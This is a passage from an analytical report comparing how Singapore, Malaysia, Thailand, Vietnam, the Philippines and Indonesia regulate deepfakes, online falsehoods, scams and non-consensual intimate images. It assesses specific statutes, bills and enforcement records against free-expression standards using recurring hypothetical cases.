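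### Private prosecutions in Thailand

In Thailand a company can bring a criminal defamation case straight to court, without going through a public prosecutor. In 2016 fourteen migrant workers from Myanmar accused Thammakaset, a poultry producer, of labour abuses, and the courts ordered it to pay them 1.7 million baht. The company brought more than 35 criminal and civil cases against over 20 people, including reporters, the workers and campaigners who supported them. In 2019 a court sentenced Suchanee Cloitre, a television journalist, to two years in prison for referring to slavery in a tweet about the workers' case. An appeal court acquitted her the following year.

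Thammakaset lost most of these cases, but the people it sued spent years in court, so counting convictions understates how harsh Thai defamation law can be. Since 2019, judges have been able to dismiss a private prosecution brought in bad faith to harass the accused. This rule is useful, but it does not apply when the complainant goes to the police and a public prosecutor takes up the case.

State prosecutors rely more on the Computer Crime Act, often combined with the offence of insulting the monarchy, which carries three to fifteen years in prison per count. Thai Lawyers for Human Rights, a group that defends many of the accused, counted about 200 people charged under the Act between July 2020 and late 2024, many of them over posts about politics or the monarchy. Thai governments answer that the monarchy is a matter of national security and that independent courts decide each case. The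 Covenant recognises national security as a legitimate aim, but that does not make years in prison for a Facebook post proportionate.

### Article 331 in Vietnam

Vietnam's broadest speech offence is hard to reconcile with even the first requirement of the test. Article 331 of the Penal Code punishes people who abuse "democratic freedoms" to infringe the interests of the state or the rights of organisations and individuals. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, or seven if the conduct harms security or public order. The article does not define when using a freedom becomes abusing it, so citizens cannot know in advance whether their speech is a crime.

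Human Rights Watch counted at least 124 people convicted under Article 331 between 2018 and February 2025, compared with 28 under its predecessor from 2011 to 2017. In February 2025 a Hanoi court sentenced Truong Huy San, a well-known journalist who writes as Huy Duc, to 30 months in prison over 13 Facebook posts. Courts also apply the article to private disputes. In 2023 the businesswoman Nguyen Phuong Hang was sentenced to three years for insulting celebrities in her livestreams. A Vietnamese prosecutor could therefore easily apply Article 331 to the chairwoman's fake confession, and almost as easily to the satirist's version.

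The complaint about Vietnam's law is that it makes criticism a crime. The foreign ministry regularly replies that the country respects free expression and punishes people only for breaking the law, which does not address that complaint. Conviction counts are also a poor guide to the chilling effect, because in a country without independent newspapers or opposition parties, many people never say the thing that would get them arrested.

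### Corrections in Singapore

Singapore's Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019 (POFMA) relies mainly on corrections. If a minister considers an online statement of fact false and action to be in the public interest, the minister can order the person who posted it to add a notice saying it is false, but the post can stay up. Individuals who ignore the order commit a crime punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of up to S$20,000. Ministers can also order removal, and people who knowingly spread harmful falsehoods face heavier penalties.

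Abbas and colleagues report from official figures that the authorities had dealt with 92 cases and issued 146 correction directions by 1 July 2026. That is about 14 cases a year since the Act came into force in October 2019. Most cases ended in a correction, with no removal, fine or imprisonment.

The government argues that a correction adds to what readers can see and takes nothing away. Ministers told parliament that the Act does not cover opinion, criticism, satire or parody, and that an author could get a court hearing within about nine days for a small fee. Corrections are an attractive response to AI-made falsehoods because they require no identifiable victim. A minister could order one on a video in which an invented woman makes false claims about Singapore.

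Critics object that ministers judge statements about their own departments. The earliest directions, in late 2019 and early 2020, went to opposition politicians and critics of the government. A minister called this a coincidence. Abbas and colleagues note that officials have used the Act repeatedly against a small number of people and organisations, but cannot tell whether this reflects selective enforcement, repeated non-compliance or both. To find out, researchers would have to compare the corrected statements with equally false ones that ministers left alone.

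The right of appeal is also limited. A judge can set a direction aside if the statement was true or was not a statement of fact. The Act does not list as a ground that the public interest did not require a correction, which is roughly the necessity question in the three-part test. An author who wants to argue that must seek judicial review, which is slower and more expensive.

It is unclear whether POFMA has silenced anyone. In 2019 more than 80 academics signed a letter warning that the bill could deter research on contested subjects, and the education ministry replied that the law would not affect academic work. Neither shows what scholars have done since. The number of directions is also weak evidence, because someone who decides against posting never receives one. The satirist with her labelled clip is safe on the government's account of the Act, but a minister would be the first to decide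 whether her label was clear enough.

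## What have Singapore and Malaysia put into new statutes?

Singapore's ministers can attach a correction to a fake video under a 2019 law that does not mention AI. Parliament has since passed four more measures that apply to AI fakes, and three of them name generated or manipulated content. Malaysia relied on its older offences for longer. In July 2026 both houses of its parliament passed a large cybercrime bill that includes a deepfake offence, but it is not yet in force.

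### Singapore's orders against scams

Singapore's Online Criminal Harms Act 2023, which began to take effect in February 2024, does not name AI. It lets designated officers, such as the police, act when they reasonably suspect that online activity furthers one of the crimes on its list, but it creates no new kind of fraud. Officers can order the person who posted the material to stop, or order a platform to disable the material or restrict the account. For scams, an officer need only suspect that the activity is preparation for one.

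The police could therefore have the bank chairwoman's investment video removed before any viewer had paid, without knowing who made it or whether the maker used AI. To prosecute someone for cheating, they would first need a suspect.

The Act also lets the government order a platform to change how it works. The police issued the first such directive in September 2025, to Meta, the owner of Facebook. Meta had to introduce measures, including facial recognition, against advertisements and accounts that impersonated senior government figures, or face a fine of up to S$1 million. In November 2025 the government gave Apple and Google directives about messages made to look as if they came from government agencies.

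It is hard to tell how much these directives have achieved. A year after the one to Meta, police were still finding Facebook advertisements showing AI-generated officers, though nobody knows how many there would have been without it. That directive covered people in public office, so it would have done less for a private banker.

### Fake candidates

In October 2024, Singapore's parliament added section 61MA to the Parliamentary Elections Act, a provision that specifically targets deepfakes. It bans online election advertising that contains a digitally generated or manipulated depiction of a candidate saying or doing something the candidate did not say or do. The depiction must be realistic enough for some members of the public to reasonably believe it. The ban runs from the issue of the writ that starts an election until polling closes.

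The test is what viewers would believe, so a prosecutor does not have to prove that the publisher intended to deceive anyone. The ban covers damaging fakes and also flattering ones, which defamation law mostly does not cover. A video in which a candidate appears to promise every household free transport harms nobody's reputation, but it could change votes. Sharing or reposting the material can also be an offence.

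The exemptions cover private messages between individuals and authorised news agencies' reports about a fake. Josephine Teo, the minister in charge of the bill, told parliament that the ban would not catch cartoons, animated characters or cosmetic changes such as beauty filters. The ban therefore does not cover a satirical clip of a candidate that is obviously a joke, but it does cover a convincing one, even if it carries a small label.

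The Returning Officer, who runs the election, decides whether to order a removal. A candidate can request one by declaring that the content is fake. Candidates who knowingly make a false declaration can be fined and lose their seat, which gives them a reason not to disown a genuine recording. This penalty is one of the few legal measures in the region that address the liar's dividend, the advantage people gain by dismissing real evidence as fake.

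The authorities do not appear to have issued any order under section 61MA during the general election of May 2025. The blocking orders they announced concerned Facebook posts by foreigners, whom a different rule bars from election advertising. Section 61MA may have deterred people from publishing deepfakes of candidates, or nobody may have tried to. The section did not cover the synthetic video of Lee Kuan Yew that circulated before the election, because he was not a candidate.

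### Intimate images without an original

Since 2020 Singapore has made it a crime to share an intimate image of someone without that person's consent. Section 377BE of the Penal Code requires that the sharer knew, or had reason to believe, that this was likely to cause the person humiliation, alarm or distress. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and the court can add a fine or caning. Possessing such images is a separate offence with a shorter maximum sentence.

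The definition of an intimate image already included altered images, and an illustration in the section described a victim's face pasted on to another person's body. But a defence lawyer could argue that the offence did not cover a picture that software generated from scratch, because there was no original to alter. The Criminal Law (Miscellaneous Amendments) Act 2025, passed that November, extended the definition to wholly generated images. The change appears to have taken effect on 30 December 2025, together with the caning provisions for scammers, so courts can have decided few cases under it.

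This offence fits the schoolboy's case far better than the general law does. Prosecutors must show that the girl did not consent and that he had reason to know the picture would hurt her. They need not show that he deceived his classmates, that they thought less of her, or that the picture was obscene. The 2019 wording excludes an image so altered that no reasonable person would believe it depicted the victim, and its illustration is a face pasted on a cartoon. The schoolboy could argue that this exclusion applies because everyone knew the picture was fake. A court would probably reject the argument, since the classmates knew whom the picture was meant to depict.

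### The Online Safety Commission

Singapore also set up a public body to remove copies of pictures from the internet, because a conviction does not do that. The Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025 created the office of Commissioner of Online Safety. The Online Safety Commission, which supports the commissioner, began work on 29 June 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Victims of online harms can turn to Online Safety Commission for help* (2026).

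Xinhua's *Singapore launches online safety commission to tackle digital abuse* (2026) describes the commission's powers. The commission can order the person who posted the material, the administrator of an online group, or the platform to remove it if there are grounds to believe online harm has occurred. Anyone who disobeys an order commits a crime. If a platform or administrator refuses, the commission can have internet providers block the site and app stores stop offering the app in Singapore. It can also help victims find out who harmed them so that they can sue under the Act. Victims of doxxing (publishing someone's personal details to harass them), intimate image abuse and image-based child abuse can go straight to the commission. Victims of harassment and stalking must normally complain to the platform first.

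The commission handles only those five harms so far. The Act lists thirteen, including online impersonation and "inauthentic material abuse", which is meant for realistic fakes of a person. The government plans to add the rest in later phases. The schoolgirl can therefore use the commission now, but the chairwoman cannot complain to it about a fake confession as such. She would have to argue that the video amounted to harassment, or apply to a court under the older harassment law.

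The commission received more than 500 reports in its first two months, most of them about doxxing and harassment, according to *500+ reports in 2 months* (Zachariah, 2026). The commissioner, Francis Ng, has spoken about a sextortion case involving AI, but the total does not show how many reports involved synthetic media. Victims have to supply evidence such as screenshots, images or videos, according to CNA's *Victims of online harassment, doxxing can get help from new government body* (2026). The commission also makes the first judgment on whether a post is harassment or harsh criticism, which could be difficult in a dispute between a customer and a shopkeeper, whatever software they used.

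| Singapore measure | Main conduct | State of mind | Who acts first | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Criminal Harms Act 2023 | Online activity that furthers a listed crime, including scams | An officer's reasonable suspicion is enough for an order | Police and other designated officers | Directives to Meta, Apple and Google in 2025 |
| Parliamentary Elections Act s 61MA | Realistic fakes of candidates in election advertising | No intent to deceive | Returning Officer | No known order in the 2025 election |
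| Penal Code s 377BE, as widened in 2025 | Sharing intimate images, including wholly generated ones, without consent | Knows or has reason to believe it will distress the victim | Police and prosecutors | Too recent for many decisions |
| Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025 | Five kinds of online harm at first, thirteen in all | Grounds to believe that harm has occurred are enough for an order | Online Safety Commission | More than 500 reports in two months |

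### Malaysia changes course

Malaysian authorities dealt with the Kulai schoolboy and the Grok images under existing law. On 4 February 2026, the communications minister assured parliament that this law applied to people who misused AI. The same day, the deputy prime minister, Ahmad Zahid Hamidi, said that a bill to replace the Computer Crimes Act 1997 would address gaps in dealing with cybercrime, according to Bernama's *Cybercrime Bill Expected to Be Tabled in March* (2026).

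The bill was introduced in June, and the lower house passed it on 1 July. That day Mr Zahid went further and called existing legislation inadequate for manipulated content and for intimate images shared without consent, according to The Star's *New cybercrime law to tackle deepfakes, intimate images, says Zahid* (2026).

*Cybercrimes Bill 2026 – Adequacy and Challenges* (2026), by the Malaysian law firm Halim Hong & Quek, points out that the 1997 Act has no fraud, forgery or identity theft offence, so prosecutors have to rely on the Penal Code. The Penal Code's cheating offence already covers the ordinary AI scam, so part of the case for the bill mistakes a gap in the 1997 Act for a gap in the law. The minister had a stronger case on intimate images, where the available charges concerned obscenity or offensive messages and not the victim's consent.

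Sallehuddin and Rahim (2026) reported in *Malaysian parliament passes Bill to prosecute complex cyber threats better* that the bill is also meant to let Malaysia meet its obligations under the Budapest Convention and the newer United Nations Convention against Cybercrime. Both treaties require countries to criminalise computer-related forgery and fraud, and the UN treaty also requires them to criminalise sharing intimate images without consent. Neither requires a general deepfake offence, so Malaysia chose to include one itself.

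The government still partly holds the older position. In November 2026 a deputy minister maintained that the Sexual Offences Against Children Act 2017 covers child abuse images made wholly by AI, and the Act's wording supports him. A state can consistently take this view of its child protection law while thinking that its law on adult victims is too narrow.

### The Cybercrimes Bill and the charges it would join

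Malaysia's upper house passed the Cybercrimes Bill 2026 on 20 July 2026. The bill was still awaiting royal assent on 27 August, according to Azmi & Associates' *Cybercrimes Bill 2026: Key Legal Concepts and Their Implications* (2026). In October, the Home Ministry expected enforcement to begin in early 2027, The Star reported. Until the minister sets a start date in the government gazette, prosecutors can use only the existing offences.

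| Offence in the bill | Intent required | Longest prison term | Nearest existing charge in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-related forgery, s 16 | That people act on false data for a legal purpose as if it were authentic | 5 years, or 7 if a valuable security is involved | Forgery, 2 years, or 7 if for cheating |
| Computer-related fraud, s 17 | Fraudulent or dishonest intent to obtain an economic benefit | 10 years | Cheating under s 420, 1 to 10 years and whipping |
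| Identity theft, s 22 | To commit or facilitate any offence | 7 years | Cheating by personation, 7 years |
| Generated or manipulated content, s 23 | To commit or facilitate any offence | 7 years | The underlying crime, or abetting it |
| Intimate images, s 24 | None beyond the sharing itself, but intent to humiliate, harm, coerce or intimidate raises the maximum | 5 years, or 7 with that intent | Selling or circulating obscene objects, 3 years |

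The fraud offence in section 17 adds little to a case in which a viewer believed the chairwoman's video and paid, because section 420 of the Penal Code is at least as severe. It is more useful when the fraud targets a computer system. Rahmat Lim & Partners describe three ways of committing it: altering computer data, interfering with a computer system, or using a system to deceive someone. A man who empties the chairwoman's account by using a generated face to pass her bank's software checks could be charged under one of the first two, so the prosecutor might not have to argue that software can be deceived. Section 17 requires that somebody lose property, so it does not apply if the man only opens a new account with an invented face. The prosecutor would then turn to forgery, because the bank relies on the false image when it makes a contract.

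The bill also punishes an attempt as severely as the completed crime, so a fraudster whose video deceives nobody could face ten years in prison, twice the Penal Code's limit for attempted cheating.

Forgery under section 16 requires a legal purpose, so it does not cover the fake confession. Where there is a legal purpose, the prosecutor has to show only that the data are inauthentic, not who viewers thought made them.

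The identity theft offence in Malaysia's Cybercrimes Bill 2026 would let the police act earlier. Halim Hong & Quek's *Cybercrimes Bill 2026: Top 7 Key Takeaways* (2026) lists the acts it covers as obtaining, supplying, using, possessing or controlling another person's identity information through a computer system. Identity information is anything that identifies a person, can do so or purports to do so, which ought to include a recognisable face or voice. Police who found recordings of the chairwoman and a script for the scam on a swindler's laptop could charge him before he made any clips. A hobbyist who had the same recordings but no criminal plan would not commit the offence. The Malaysian drafters wrote that limit into the bill, whereas the Philippine Supreme Court had to read a similar one into its country's identity theft law.

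### A deepfake offence that depends on another crime

Section 23 is the part of the bill that most resembles a deepfake statute. It covers anyone who transmits, publishes, sells or otherwise makes available visual or audio content that a computer system has generated or manipulated. The content must resemble an existing person, object, place, entity or event and falsely appear authentic or truthful. That definition closely follows the European Union's, but the Malaysian section also requires the person to intend to commit or facilitate an offence under any written law.

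This last element protects most lawful uses. Azmi & Associates read the section as not criminalising content merely because AI made it, and Mr Zahid told parliament the same, according to Bernama's *Dewan Rakyat Approves Cybercrimes Bill 2026* (2026). A film studio or a satirist who clearly labels the work intends no crime. The comedian who leaves her fake confession unlabelled for a day could still face a charge of criminal defamation, but she is probably safe under section 23 because it requires that she intended to commit an offence.

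Although section 23 applies only to someone who already intends another crime, it makes the seller of a fake a principal offender, so the prosecutor no longer has to show that a buyer went on to commit the fraud. It also raises the maximum sentence for minor crimes. A person who defames the chairwoman in writing faces up to two years in prison, or up to seven if he uses a deepfake and intends to defame her. For fraud, however, section 23 has a lower maximum than the cheating offence.

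Most of the risk to speech therefore comes from the phrase "any written law". Malaysia's written law includes the Sedition Act and section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act, the ban on offensive messages that prosecutors used against Heidy Quah. An artist who meant to mock a ruler with an AI-made video could face seven years in prison if a court found that he had intended to commit sedition. He already risked prison under the older law, though the sentence would have been shorter.

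ARTICLE 19, the Centre for Independent Journalism and the campaign group Sinar Project object to section 23 for a different reason. ARTICLE 19's *Malaysia* (2026) warns that the section could criminalise satire, art, journalism and criticism of the government. But its summary of the offence leaves out the requirement of criminal intent, so the objection is weaker than it looks. The section increases the legal risk for some satire, but only where another law already makes that satire a crime. Several members of parliament asked for a clearer definition of AI-generated content to protect satire and political criticism, but a shorter list of underlying offences would help more.

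The word "existing" in section 23 could cause problems in court. The European Commission reads the word to include anything that could plausibly exist, but its guidelines do not bind Malaysian judges, who have to decide what a criminal statute clearly prohibits. If a judge reads it literally, a swindler who invents a chairwoman has not committed the offence. The section also does not cover someone who keeps a video on a laptop without making it available to anyone.

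### Malaysia's offence for intimate images

Section 24 punishes anyone who shares an intimate image through a computer system. An intimate image is a visual recording "made by any means, whether altered or otherwise" that is sexual in nature and shows a person's sexual parts or a person engaged in sexual activity. Azmi & Associates note that section 24 covers victims of any age, while the 2017 Act protects only children. They add that it is meant to overcome limits in section 507E of the Penal Code, a 2025 offence of publishing someone's identity information to harass them.

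The section would be an improvement for victims like those in Kulai. The boy who sold the pictures would face up to five years in prison, or seven if he meant to humiliate the girls, compared with three under the obscenity section. His wish to make money would not matter, though it might defeat a charge under section 233.

The Malaysian section has two weaknesses that Singapore's law mostly avoids. First, it refers to a "recording" in which "a person" is exposed, which describes a photograph better than a software-generated picture. The defence could argue that the body in the picture belongs to nobody. Rahmat Lim & Partners think the section covers intimate deepfakes, and the words "by any means" support that reading, but Singapore amended its statute to remove any doubt. Second, the section requires sexual parts to be exposed, so it leaves out pictures that dress a woman in a bikini, which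 were common among the Grok images. Singapore's definition includes parts covered only by underwear.

The more serious weakness concerns consent. ARTICLE 19 objects that section 24 does not distinguish consensual from non-consensual images and appears to criminalise pornography in general. The law firms' summaries of the basic offence do not mention consent either. If ARTICLE 19 is right, a man who sends his wife a naked picture of himself has technically committed the offence. Malaysia's definition of an intimate image resembles the UN convention's, but the convention's offence applies only when the person depicted has not consented. Prosecutors will presumably not charge the husband, but a law against violating consent should not rely on their restraint to exclude people who consented.

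### The fight over investigative powers

Malaysian critics have objected more to the powers that come with these offences than to the offences themselves. The bill had its first reading on 22 June and passed the lower house nine days later by voice vote, after 48 members had spoken. ARTICLE 19 and its partners asked the government to send it to a parliamentary select committee first. The Malaysian Media Council made the same request and warned that without adequate safeguards the bill could undermine media freedom, as The Star's *MMC calls for Parliamentary Select Committee review of new Cybercrimes Bill* (2026) reported. The council does not oppose cybercrime law as such, and the summary of its *Cybercrimes Bill overreaching, should be subjected to parliamentary scrutiny* (2026) calls the government's effort laudable.

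ARTICLE 19's objections mostly concern oversight of investigators. Section 28 requires a magistrate's warrant for a search, but section 29 lets an officer search without one if he has reasonable cause to believe that getting a warrant would adversely affect the investigation, and nobody reviews his decision. Section 30 keeps a warrant valid even if it has a defect or mistake. Section 36 lets an officer demand passwords and decryption codes during a search, and anyone who refuses faces up to three years in prison.

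Officers can also order a company to preserve or hand over a user's data, and forbid it to tell anyone about the order. ARTICLE 19 notes that the wording might bar the company from telling even its lawyer. The Public Prosecutor can, without a judge's approval, require service providers to collect traffic data (records of who communicated with whom, and when) and to intercept the content of messages as people send them.

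Mr Zahid replied that the bill grants no absolute powers. An officer may issue a preservation notice only if satisfied that the investigation reasonably requires the data and that somebody might delete or alter them. Sallehuddin and Rahim reported that access is limited to the data specified in a written notice. Mr Zahid also denied that the bill was a means of controlling political differences or restricting speech, according to Berita Harian's *Zahid* (2026).

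These replies do not address the main complaint. The rule that an officer must be satisfied limits the officer, but he decides for himself whether he has met it. The assurance about written notices concerns data that companies hold, so it does not address the objections to searches without a warrant or to interception.

According to ARTICLE 19, section 48 of the cybercrime bill extends the powers over passwords, user data and interception to offences under other written laws. An officer investigating a Facebook post under the Sedition Act could then use these powers, which parliament debated largely as a response to scams, even if the post contained no deepfake.

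Some of the other criticisms are weaker. ARTICLE 19 says that section 15 criminalises merely possessing a device that could be used to commit an offence, but Rahmat Lim & Partners and Halim Hong & Quek both describe an offence that requires criminal intent. The complaint about company officers is fairer. If a company is convicted, section 59 presumes its directors and managers guilty unless they show that they did not know of the offence, or that they did not consent to it and took reasonable care. Halim Hong & Quek regard this as a useful incentive to train staff. An editor whose news site published a manipulated recording by mistake may disagree, although the site would first have to be convicted, which requires intent.

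Investigators need some new powers. Halim Hong & Quek, who welcome the bill, write that identifying the person at the keyboard is still the greatest obstacle and that drafting alone cannot remove it. Platform data may be the only way to trace an anonymous swindler, and companies routinely delete it. Letting an officer order the data preserved, and a judge then decide whether it must be disclosed, would keep it available with less risk. The bill also applies abroad if a computer system in Malaysia is involved or the victim is a Malaysian citizen. Analysts told Daniele (2026, *Malaysia set for 'timely' overhaul of old law*) that this would give the authorities greater reach against criminals overseas. Azmi & Associates caution that another country still has to cooperate before anyone is arrested.

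### Duties on companies in Malaysia

Malaysia began regulating platforms before it wrote the new offences. The Online Safety Act 2025 has been in force since 1 January 2026. The law minister, Azalina Othman Said, said it would strengthen the authorities' powers over digital platforms, especially to protect children, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Online Safety Act to be enforced soon, says Azalina*.

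The Act requires licensed platforms and network companies to reduce users' exposure to harmful content, offer ways to report it, and make the worst of it, including child sexual abuse material and financial fraud, inaccessible. These duties apply whether or not the content was made with AI. MCMC, the communications regulator, enforces the Act. A company that neglects its duties can face a penalty of up to RM10 million, but the Act does not punish people who post deepfakes. Private messages are exempt, so the duties no longer cover a scam once it moves to a private chat.

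Removals of deepfakes in Malaysia rose more than fourfold in the first two months of 2026. The Act may have contributed, but the Grok scandal broke in the same week, and the figures don't distinguish their effects.

The Cybercrimes Bill will overlap with this Act. The bill requires service providers to take necessary measures, which it does not define, to prevent people from using their services for cybercrime. Officers can also send them written notices to block access or remove content. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners, the maximum penalty for failing in these duties is RM1 million and ten years in prison, which gives providers a strong reason to remove content before checking whether they need to. Some members of parliament proposed a faster way to remove pornographic deepfakes. Mr Zahid promised closer cooperation with MCMC and the platforms.

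Malaysia also expects an AI Governance Bill in early 2027. The Online Safety Act applies to companies that carry content, and most of the Cybercrimes Bill applies to people who misuse it. Neither contains detailed rules for companies that build image generators, such as xAI, whose Grok began undressing people in images on request. The obvious way for the new bill to add to the law on deepfakes would be to set such rules.

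## Which routes have the Philippines, Indonesia, Thailand and Vietnam taken?

Of these four countries, only Vietnam has a general AI law in force. Thailand has a draft of one, Indonesia is preparing two presidential regulations, and the lower house of the Philippine Congress has passed a bill against false information that covers undisclosed AI content. Police in all four still rely mainly on laws not specific to AI.

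### What the Philippine police asked for

In May 2026 Melvin Matibag, director of the Philippines' National Bureau of Investigation, asked Congress for a law against troll farms, fake accounts and deceptive AI-generated content. The bureau can act against investment and love scams under the Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012, but he said it had no legal basis for pursuing organised troll farms, which run large numbers of fake accounts to sway opinion (Escosio, 2026, *NBI seeks law vs troll farms, AI deepfakes*).

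He was right about scams, and largely right about troll farms. A troll farm that spreads invented praise of a politician takes nobody's money, and if it defames no identifiable person it may commit no crime. But AI did not create this gap, which exists for posts written by hand too. The bureau was already acting without a new law. Mr Matibag said it had removed more than 2,000 fake accounts since he took office, with Meta's cooperation, and that some of the people behind them already faced charges. He also wanted the law to authorise monitoring, which would affect many people who have done nothing wrong.

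### The House bill and its critics

The Philippine House of Representatives moved quickly on House Bill 9465, the Digital Media Anti-False Information Act. The bill merged 16 earlier measures and passed its second reading on 26 May, the day its committee report arrived, according to Bulatlat's *Swift dev't of anti-disinformation bill alarms groups* (2026). The House approved it on 3 June by 286 votes to three.

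The Philippine House bill punishes anyone who knowingly creates, finances, directs or materially assists false information intended to cause "verifiable public harm" or seriously threaten national security. The penalty is six to twelve years in prison and a fine of 500,000 to two million pesos. The bill also covers AI-generated or manipulated images, video and audio released without proper disclosure to mislead the public, according to GMA News' *House OKs bill punishing fake news peddlers with prison term, P2M fine*. People who merely like or share a post are not liable unless prosecutors prove that they knowingly and materially took part in the disinformation.

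As written, this is narrower than most false-information offences in the region. It requires actual knowledge and an intent to harm, and it exempts satire, journalism, criticism of the government and academic work. Someone who spread the bank chairwoman's fake confession to start a run on the bank would probably be guilty. The schoolboy would not, because humiliating one classmate is not an attempt to harm the public. The comedian who left her stunt unlabelled for a day meant to mislead people, so she would depend on the exemption for satire. If convicted, she would face a minimum sentence of six years.

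Journalists doubt the exemptions would work. *Fake news bill in Philippines* (Cepeda, 2026) reported that 67 newsrooms and more than 80 journalists had signed a statement against the bill. Justin Daduya of the Sigla Research Center, a think-tank in Manila, objected to loose terms such as "verifiable public harm" and "materially assists". He compared the bill with the Anti-Terrorism Act of 2020, which also set a demanding test of intent but which, he said, the authorities have used against government critics. Other critics fear the exemption for journalism would help people with press accreditation more than ordinary citizens.

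The Philippines' experience with cyberlibel supports these concerns, because most of the burden fell on people who were never convicted. A satirist who relies on an exemption may likewise have to pay for a defence before a judge considers the exemption. Sandro Marcos, the president's son and the bill's lead author, called the concerns "actually very valid" but said that nobody intended to censor anyone.

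The Senate had not begun to debate the subject by August. A leadership dispute in June had left the responsible committee without a chairman. The Senate also has other bills to consider. *More moves to regulate online disinformation* (Chua, 2026) found that the wider set of proposals in Congress includes official takedown orders. Some proposals would treat journalists as aggravated offenders who face the maximum penalty, whereas the House bill exempts them. Some media advocates would prefer a general framework for responsible AI use, according to *Philippine anti-online disinformation bill feared to threaten freedom of speech* (Eco-Business).

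### Rights in a face

Another Philippine proposal, House Bill 3214, the Deepfake Regulation Act, centres on the person depicted. Anyone who knowingly created or distributed a deepfake, or refused to take one down, would face two to five years in prison. Platforms that ignored a takedown order would be fined 50,000 pesos (about US$875) a day, according to de Leon (2025), in *Of copyright, Denmark and deepfakes*. The daily fine is small for a company of Meta's size, but the offence could cover someone who makes a deepfake and never shares it.

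The bill also encourages people to register their likeness as a trademark. That might suit an actor who sells endorsements, but it is an odd remedy for a schoolgirl who sells nothing, because a trademark distinguishes one trader's goods or services from another's. Divina Ilas-Panganiban, a Manila lawyer whom de Leon interviewed about Denmark's copyright proposal, thought privacy, human rights and cybersecurity law protected faces and voices better than copyright.

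The Philippines' privacy regulator thinks existing law already covers deepfakes of real people. *Using real person's face, likeness in AI media is illegal* (Ramirez, 2026) reports an 11 August reminder from the National Privacy Commission that generating pictures or videos from a real person's face and sharing them breaches data privacy law. The Data Privacy Act of 2012 punishes processing personal information without consent or another lawful ground with one to three years in prison. A prosecutor need not show that the picture deceived anyone or was obscene, so the Act fits the schoolgirl's case better than fraud, forgery or libel law does.

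As worded, however, the reminder is broader than the Act, which excludes information processed for journalistic, artistic or literary purposes, or for purely personal or household affairs. The satirist therefore has a defence, and the man with the unshared video probably does too. The Act does not protect an invented chairwoman, because she has no personal information.

In September 2024 the Commission on Elections, which runs Philippine elections, issued rules for the May 2025 midterm campaign without waiting for Congress. The rules required candidates and parties to register their official online accounts and disclose AI in their campaign material, and banned deepfakes that spread falsehoods about candidates. The commission first wanted private individuals who campaigned online to register too, but dropped the idea after objections. It could act quickly because it already regulated candidates.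 The rules worked best on people who were easy to find, because anonymous troll farms do not register their accounts.

### Indonesia waits for two regulations

Indonesian police have less need for a new offence because Article 35 of the Electronic Information and Transactions Law (ITE Law) already lets them pursue anyone who makes false data look authentic, and the fraud and defamation articles of the new criminal code cover much of the rest. The communications ministry can also block a service, as it did with Grok.

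The Personal Data Protection Law of 2022 adds a narrower offence. Article 66 bans creating false personal data, or falsifying existing data, to benefit oneself or someone else in a way that could cause another person loss. The 2022 text sets a maximum of six years in prison. A court could plausibly treat a fake video of the chairwoman's face and voice as false personal data, though this is untested. If it did, the swindler who posts the fake investment pitch would meet every element of the offence. The student who posted the picture of two presidents kissing would not, since she gained nothing by it.

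Article 66 therefore distinguishes fraud from satire much better than Article 35 does. Prosecutors have little reason to prefer it, though, because Article 35 requires less proof and its maximum sentence is twice as long. If Indonesia's parliament amends Article 35, it could borrow the requirements of gain and loss from the country's data law.

Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, stressed the urgent need for rules specific to AI in June 2026, according to Antara News' *Minister highlights urgency of specific AI laws for Indonesia* (2026). That month her ministry sent two draft presidential regulations, one on AI ethics and the other on a national AI roadmap for 2026 to 2029, to the State Secretariat, which prepares documents for the president. According to Juwita's *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch* (2026), the drafts set broad principles and are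 meant to attract investment.

The roadmap is mainly a plan for using AI. It sets out how ministries and regional governments should adopt the technology, especially in the president's priority programmes, such as free meals (Widianto, 2026, *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programs*). The government was still preparing both regulations in mid-July, according to CNN Indonesia's *Pemerintah Siapkan Perpres hingga Etika AI* (2026), and the president does not appear to have issued either since.

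Even if he signs the regulations, they cannot create a deepfake offence. Under Indonesia's 2011 law on legislation, only statutes and regional regulations may contain criminal penalties, so the police would have the same charges for deepfakes as they do now. The Jakarta Post editorial *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026) called executive orders and decrees insufficient for a technology with such large consequences. The regulations might help with labelling if the ethics rules end up specifying how companies should mark AI content.

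### Thailand's warning and its draft Act

Thailand's official position in June 2026, set out in a warning from the Anti-Fake News Centre, was that existing law already covers deepfakes. The Nation Thailand reported that this applies when the conduct meets the relevant legal conditions. Section 16 of the Computer Crime Act, which covers humiliating altered pictures, makes this position more convincing in Thailand than it would be in most of the region.

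A few weeks later another Thai agency, the Electronic Transactions Development Agency, published a draft AI Act. It had consulted on the law's principles in 2025, and its consultation on the draft closed on 14 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Prohibition of goods and services in principles of Artificial Intelligence Act* lists the agency as processing the responses.

The draft does not conflict with the warning because it regulates different things. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) describes duties at three stages. Developers of systems that generate or alter images, sound or video would have to embed machine-readable marks. People who put AI-made content into public systems would have to disclose that AI made it if it concerned certain sensitive subjects, including elections, the credibility of investments, and impersonation. Platforms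 would have to offer ways to report content, verify it and display labels. Administrative fines would range from one million to five million baht, and AI used only for personal or household activities would be exempt.

The chairwoman's investment video falls under at least two of the sensitive subjects. The swindler will not label it, because a labelled fake would persuade few investors, and he already risks prison for fraud, so a fine will not worry him much. The platform's duties matter more because they apply even if nobody finds him. The satirist gains little from obeying the draft's labelling rule, because section 16 can still cover a labelled caricature. Thai legislators could encourage labelling by excluding clearly labelled fakes from section 16.

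The draft would also make companies jointly liable for damage even when nobody acted deliberately or negligently. The only defences would be events beyond their control, the victim's own conduct and compliance with an official order. If the rule covers harm to reputation, it might help a chairwoman whom a chatbot falsely accused of theft, because she would not have to show that the company was at fault.

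Thailand has already gone further than the draft in protecting scam victims. An emergency decree of April 2025 makes banks, telephone companies and social media platforms share the losses from online scams if they fail to meet official standards, whether or not the scammer used AI. This gives the companies a financial reason to stop the fakes.

### Vietnam requires labels

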